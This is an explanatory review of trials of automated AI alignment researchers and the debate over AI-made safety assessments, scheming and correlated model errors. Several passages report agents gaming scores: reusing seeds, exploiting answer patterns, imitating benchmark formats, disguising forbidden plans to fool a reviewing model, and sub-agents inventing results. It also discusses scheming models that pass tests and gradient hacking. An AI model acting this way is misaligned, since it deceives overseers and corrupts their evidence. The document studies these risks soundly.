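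In the trial, agents that each began with a different vague suggestion made far more progress than agents that began with none, which soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic infers that trying enough ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. A funder could use this approach only if ideas were cheap to try and their results easy to score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods from the chat task also worked for judging solutions in maths and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse, because it relied on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

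They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but it gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale.

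The agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues also caught agents working out which model had written each program, since some models made more mistakes than others. They caught agents resubmitting the same method with different random numbers to keep the luckiest result, too. The team disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

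### Fixing ten known failures

The second trial covered problems that users might meet, such as deception, sycophancy and help with harmful requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten such failures, one at a time. The agents devised ways to train small open models to behave better. Each attempt could use one processor for about half an hour.

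Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is 32%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by ignoring one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

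An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the combined result for each failure. The best method closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 67% for disguised harmful requests, but only 26% for sycophancy.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the team picked for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team also audited the trained models with Petri, an open tool that works much as Leike describes, and found less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise.

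For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best proposal for all seven after searching for 6.4 hours on average. The researchers never saw how their methods scored and could not revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winning method is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

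Giving agents a researcher's proposal as a starting point did not improve their results. Without one, they explored a rather narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. If that approach had a flaw that the benchmarks missed, nearly all the agents' work on the problem would share it. Bowkis and colleagues warn about such shared errors when copies of one model do most of the research.

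The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the model reviewing proposals would approve it. Some attempts involved more than one of these tricks. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the team reported as the best. But Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and reviewed the suspicious cases, so it may have missed tricks that a different model or a person would have caught.

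In an early extension, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% for alignment in the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. This score is less independent evidence than the earlier audits, because the agent was optimising it directly. The unfinished version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

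In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. The later version says only that the team set the benchmarks and evaluations in advance. That is more accurate, because AI models grade some of the benchmarks and people decided what all of them should measure. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to failures that nobody has yet turned into a test.

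### Agents with only a question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task with no score to improve. They took a central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and later asked researchers from those papers to grade the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for.

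The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, as in Chen's trial. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and full web access. They had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Chance affects many conference decisions, but it probably would not have changed these two. The reviewers objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what the agents had done. One reviewer complained that an agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying a few that didn't.

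The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature without human help, apart from one software bug that the team had to fix. Their first ideas resembled the team's early approaches, but their judgement failed when those ideas ran into problems. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the method it was looking for did not exist.

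These failures happened largely because the agents allocated their resources poorly. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after tests that were too small to be informative. If a small test misses a real effect half the time, an agent that drops an idea after one failed test will discard half of its good ideas. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so they could have paid for larger tests.

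Together with Chen's trial, this is some evidence that having a score matters a great deal. Chen's agents were built on the same model, and they outdid human proposals when they could use benchmarks to see which methods worked. But the trials differed in other ways. Chen's agents needed a method that improved a few numbers and could make about 150 attempts, while Kirgis's agents had to produce a whole paper and each had one chance to impress an expert.

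Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with claims that would have made a more exciting paper, but dropped those claims when the results contradicted them. They delegated some work to assistants, which misreported or invented results five times. The main agents had instructions to check this work and caught every case. This is a much better record than the one Greenblatt describes. The difference may partly depend on definitions, because some of the team thought that settling for a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking.

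The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had held the agents back. The new agent found more realistic data but made many of the same mistakes. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample, and six days is far less than the authors spent on their own work. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They had asked twelve colleagues for predictions beforehand. The median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections did not surprise most of them, but nearly all had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical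 errors.

The agents could also get reviews from AI models while they worked. Over fifteen rounds, the reviewer built into their set-up never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. It listed the most serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and these results don't show that AI models can already judge research better than they can do it.

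## The dispute over training AI to make safety assessments

AI models now produce much of the evidence about whether other models are safe, but people still draw the overall conclusions. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests. Some developers also write risk reports, which use the tests to argue how much harm a model could do. Anthropic tried this format in 2025 with a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, which METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed. Developers also survey their staff. Bowkis and colleagues cite an employee survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and note that such surveys can imply an overall safety assessment.

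Leike has said he would be sceptical if automated auditing were the only evidence that models are becoming better aligned. He also relies on fixed sets of tests, tools that examine a model's internal workings, investigations by researchers, and the experience of millions of users. Agreement among such different sources is stronger evidence than another round of audits. But none of them shows how a model will act once it can do serious harm, and there is no rule for how much weight to give each.

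### The Institute's argument

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that several researchers have proposed in different forms. A developer starts with AI agents that it has good reason to think are not scheming. These agents work with human researchers to study the next generation of agents and estimate the chance that the new agents are scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new agents join the work and help assess their successors. Each assessment therefore has to cover whether the new agents are scheming and whether anyone will be able to judge their research.

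Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer following this plan will become confident in a false conclusion even if no agent tries to mislead anyone. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation, but they set those possibilities aside.

One argument in the dispute starts from the fact that nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to judge how much they can conclude from indirect evidence. For example, if a detector catches lies in a small model trained to lie, they must judge whether it would also catch lies in a larger model that learned to lie on its own.

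An assessor then has to combine many uncertain results. This is hard because the results share sources of error. The agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the experiments share methods and concepts. An assessor who overlooks these links will be too confident, even if the uncertainty estimate in every paper is correct.

Training agents on people's approval doesn't solve the problem if people approve of wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistaken approval to be a bigger problem for research done by agents than for research done by people, partly because agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce papers faster than people can carefully review them. Eventually, the argument that a very capable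 model is safe may depend on concepts no reviewer understands.

Most sciences can recover from errors because later results expose them. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the luminiferous aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. With a very powerful model, the event that exposes an error could be a catastrophe, so they conclude that agents must learn to make safety assessments reliably the first time.

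The remaining options are transfer from easier tasks and scalable oversight, and Bowkis and colleagues think neither is ready. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a deductive argument, which fails if any step is false. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no good way to recombine them. Some parts also remain hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a real one. Breaking up the assessment still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often they are.

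The argument also covers steering research and allocating resources, though Bowkis and colleagues discuss these only briefly. In their sketch of a late stage of automation, agents invent new lines of research and new measures of progress, while people act like a funding body reviewing what its grants have produced. If people miss a flaw in an agent's measure, the flaw affects every project that optimises the measure. Allocation also affects how independent the evidence is, because the results of ten projects built on the same idea could all be wrong for the same reason.

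### Ten papers and one assumption

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, then reads ten papers. Each reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is, for example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.002%.

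Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, roughly the theory that a trained model behaves like a character it learned from human writing. If the assumption is false, the experiments can't detect scheming, and each has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the model is scheming.

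If the model is not scheming, all ten papers are favourable with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it is scheming and the assumption is true, the probability is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If it is scheming and the assumption is false, the probability is 35% again. Since the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, a scheming model gets ten favourable papers about 3.5% of the time, a tenth as often as a model that isn't scheming. The chance of scheming is therefore one in eleven, or about 9%.

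More generally, after n favourable papers the odds of scheming are 0.1 + 0.9/3ⁿ to 1.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | almost zero | 9.1% |

After about five papers that rely on the same assumption, more of them add almost nothing. A scheming model is unlikely to get a long run of favourable results unless the assumption is false, and these papers can't rule that out. Ten favourable results out of ten should even raise the assessor's estimate of the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%.

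Other evidence would help much more than an eleventh paper like the first ten. One favourable paper that doesn't rely on the assumption would cut the chance of scheming from 9% to 3%. Research that lowers the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would cut the chance of scheming to 1%. A funder who understood this would pay for either of these first.

It is hard to know that the assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If that chance is q, a long run of favourable papers leaves the chance of scheming at q/(1 + q), which is 23% when q is 30%. The whole assessment then depends on q, which none of the papers provides, and the assessor may not have noticed the assumption. The relevant q is the chance that the assumption is false if the model is scheming, which may be higher than for an ordinary model. For example, a model might learn to manipulate its own training to preserve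 its goals, known as gradient hacking, which would undermine every paper that had treated this as impossible.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another in ways that checking them two at a time may not reveal. Suppose someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match. The result of either coin reveals nothing about the other or about whether they match, but any two of these facts determine the third.

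Bowkis and colleagues discuss some partial remedies. Safety engineers can draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram showing which claims depend on which and how strongly, but it includes only the links that somebody has thought of. An assessor could rely on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. These studies would be scored by how well a second agent, reading only them, could predict the conclusions of the original papers. People could then review these few studies carefully. However, if the original papers all share a false assumption, studies that score well may preserve the error.

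### How often models make the same mistake

Automating research makes this problem worse if AI models share more errors than human researchers do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

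Bad questions may explain some of this. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and people might choose them too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. One judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from another company's stronger model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model got 41% right and the stronger one 51%.

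A panel of judges with shared errors is worth fewer independent judges than it contains. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a common estimate of the effective number is

k/(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, whereas a simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

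Kohli also gives effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This suggests people's errors are more independent, but the comparison favours people. The answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake most people make would count as the right answer.

More recent models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On average, the three were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges with that accuracy would both be wrong 0.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.56.

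Five weaker open models made more mistakes, but mostly different ones. Adding them to a panel of six strong models doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. On a second set of comparisons, the mixed panel did best. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get more independent opinions, and needs some trusted answers to tell whether that is worthwhile.

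Using models from several companies may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a 2026 study of AI agents in financial markets, found that errors were more correlated between two strong models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

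An automated research programme might run many copies of one model, which would have even more in common than different models do. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 study of simulated prediction markets, estimates that ten copies have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. According to its title, training on preferences is the cause. Hossain and colleagues tested a related explanation by training three small models with reinforcement learning, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly. But this training barely changed their accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about the much heavier training of leading models.

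Forecasts are closer to a safety assessment because they are probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. These figures probably overstate how similar the models' judgements are, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who say 50% before every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake.

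All these studies used questions with short answers and an answer key. They give good reason to distrust agreement among models, but they don't show how often AIs doing research would share a false assumption, or whether human researchers would do so less often.

### Leike's case for automating the research

Leike agrees that aligning a superintelligence is an unsolved problem, but he doesn't think people have to solve it directly. In *Alignment is not solved*, he sets the goal of building a model that is as good at alignment research as his team, and aligned well enough that the team members trust it more than they trust themselves. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, this model can too.

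He thinks much of the research can already proceed without good taste, because it has a measure to improve. Besides PGR and automated auditing, he cites automated red teaming as a measure of progress on control, which studies safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned. The trials of automated researchers partly support him, since agents raised such scores quickly. One reader of the post objected that PGR may not capture the hard problem researchers care about, even though they can compute it.

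Leike also expects people to be able to check the work, because a human-level researcher would produce work that people can read, on a subject his team knows well. If the model has poor taste, it could try many ideas, filter the findings, and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition is a good way to catch lucky results, but if an experiment relies on a false assumption, repeating it will usually give the same wrong answer, as in the ten-paper example.

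He expects the change to be gradual, which would let developers improve their safeguards along with the models. During 2025, Claude took over almost all of the team's research coding and most of its transcript reading. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The poll shows that the tools save a lot of work, but not that they can make the hardest judgements. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have also passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Brainstorming is closer to research taste, though the interview tests whether ideas seem good to the interviewers before anyone has tried them.

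### Pfau's objections

Jacob Pfau, who wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Bowkis, Buhl and Irving, challenged Leike in the comments on the post. He argued that human science is trustworthy because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the research, the field loses that protection.

Leike agreed that this was a worry. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, and to change the models' instructions when they find shared errors. Human reviewers could help even if they were less accurate than the models, much as the weak judges added independent opinions to Hossain's panel. But they would have to notice the errors first, and training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people miss. Even careful reading of each paper may not reveal an assumption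 that everyone in the field accepts.

Pfau next objected that fuzzy judgements are part of every stage of research, so nobody can check them separately. An agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to report. Leike replied that most of these choices don't matter much. He added that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the biggest weak points of his plan, and that he would love to see more people working on it.

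Researchers can measure how much such choices matter. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Every team had made defensible choices, but those choices could combine to change the conclusion. AI agents could similarly repeat a safety analysis many times, making different reasonable choices each time. If the estimated risk stayed nearly the same, that would support Leike's position, although the experiment wouldn't reveal an error common to all the versions.

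Pfau also worried that models' judgement would get worse as their abilities surpassed those of people. Today, models can learn how checkable work relates to good judgement from human examples, such as mathematicians' explanations of their proofs. Beyond human ability, models have fewer such examples and learn more from people's preferences, which are less reliable. Leike answered that a human-level automated researcher doesn't need to generalise far beyond people, because developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same work. He said it is not very clear how to go much further, but that figuring this out would be the automated researcher's job.

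In reply, Pfau said he was more concerned that models would become too good in ways people can't follow. An experienced scientist's research taste is hard to put into words, and a model that does many papers' worth of work in a week could develop even richer taste. People would then have to let it steer the research for reasons they don't understand, or give up much of the speed it offers. This matters most when deciding how to allocate resources. A funder could learn to trust the model's choices if they had a good record of results, but safety research may not provide such a record in time.

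Leike and Pfau partly disagree about whether human-level judgement is good enough. A model trained on data from alignment researchers would learn their shared mistakes along with their skills. Leike can accept this if human researchers would eventually have solved the problem anyway. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that even people can make these assessments reliably, so they don't think matching human judgement would be enough.

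### Three ways to check research

Carlsmith divides research according to how people evaluate it, which helps to show where Leike's case is strongest.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | Run experiments and interpret them | Finding out what makes a model deceptive |
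| Conceptual | Think and argue | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe |

Carlsmith says people have a good record in normal science because they can test predictions and check the mathematics. Their record is much weaker in conceptual work such as philosophy and predicting the future, where disagreements persist. He therefore expects AI to automate empirical research first. He is cautiously optimistic that this research will be enough to build a trustworthy human-level researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

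Assessing safety and choosing between empirical projects, the two tasks at issue here, are both at least partly conceptual. Carlsmith says conceptual work can help with both. Most of the areas that Leike calls measurable are number-go-up research, which aims to improve a metric. Success in those areas could provide excellent evidence for a safety assessment without settling how to combine that evidence.

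Even human-level research may be harder to trust when an AI model produces it. People evaluating a colleague's work usually have reason to believe the colleague is trying to do good research, but Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get about a model. He also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't obvious whose standards a "top human-level" model should meet.

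He takes some comfort in other fields having similar problems, because companies that want AI to do biology or plan a business have a strong incentive to develop good ways to evaluate its work. However, those methods might arrive after AI has greatly accelerated its own development.

### Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

Griffin expects research on capabilities to get safer feedback than research on alignment. He argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that automated alignment could fail, even though the problem has a solution, if alignment research still lacks such feedback when AI begins to improve itself. He says the outcome depends on whether researchers solve alignment for each level of capability before models reach it.

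Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, is more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He gives three reasons why no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else: new models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

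If he is right, a wrong assessment might cause a serious but limited accident, and developers could learn from it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a small example. But even if progress is smooth, developers may not see the mistakes. A scheming model that behaves well whenever it expects bad behavior to be caught would show them nothing to correct, and several successive models could pass the same faulty tests.

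Leike also expects developers to improve their safeguards step by step, but thinks this will be harder with superhuman models. Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of its alignment work, told Transformer much the same. These researchers mostly agree that learning from mistakes works now, but are less sure it will keep working when people can no longer understand what the models do.

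### Which claims experiments can test

The best-tested claim in this dispute is that judges can approve answers that are wrong. Experiments show that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but also that a critic can sometimes keep a weak judge's verdicts useful. Researchers can keep measuring the size of the problem on different tasks, as long as they know the correct answers and the judges don't.

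Researchers should also be able to test how well people and models combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A version of this contest could hide one false assumption beneath ten otherwise sound papers and ask the assessors for a probability. The organisers would know which assumption was false, and could see whether an assessor's answer was closer to 0.002% or 9%. With enough cases, they could use the results as a reward for training. A model that did well would have learned to find planted false assumptions, but real ones may be harder to notice.

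Indirect measures of safety are harder to test. Researchers can give a model a hidden flaw and see whether the usual tests find it. Leike reports that so far researchers have had to push models hard to make them misaligned, and that more RLHF then removed the problem. This is encouraging for current models, but the researchers knew what flaw to look for, and a more capable model might hide its flaws better.

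No laboratory experiment can show whether the first fatal error will leave time to correct it. Developers can at least record the probabilities in their safety assessments and compare them with what happens after release. If they predict minor failures accurately for several generations of models, their methods will deserve more trust. But even assessors with an excellent record on models that people could withdraw might be wrong about the first model that people can't withdraw.
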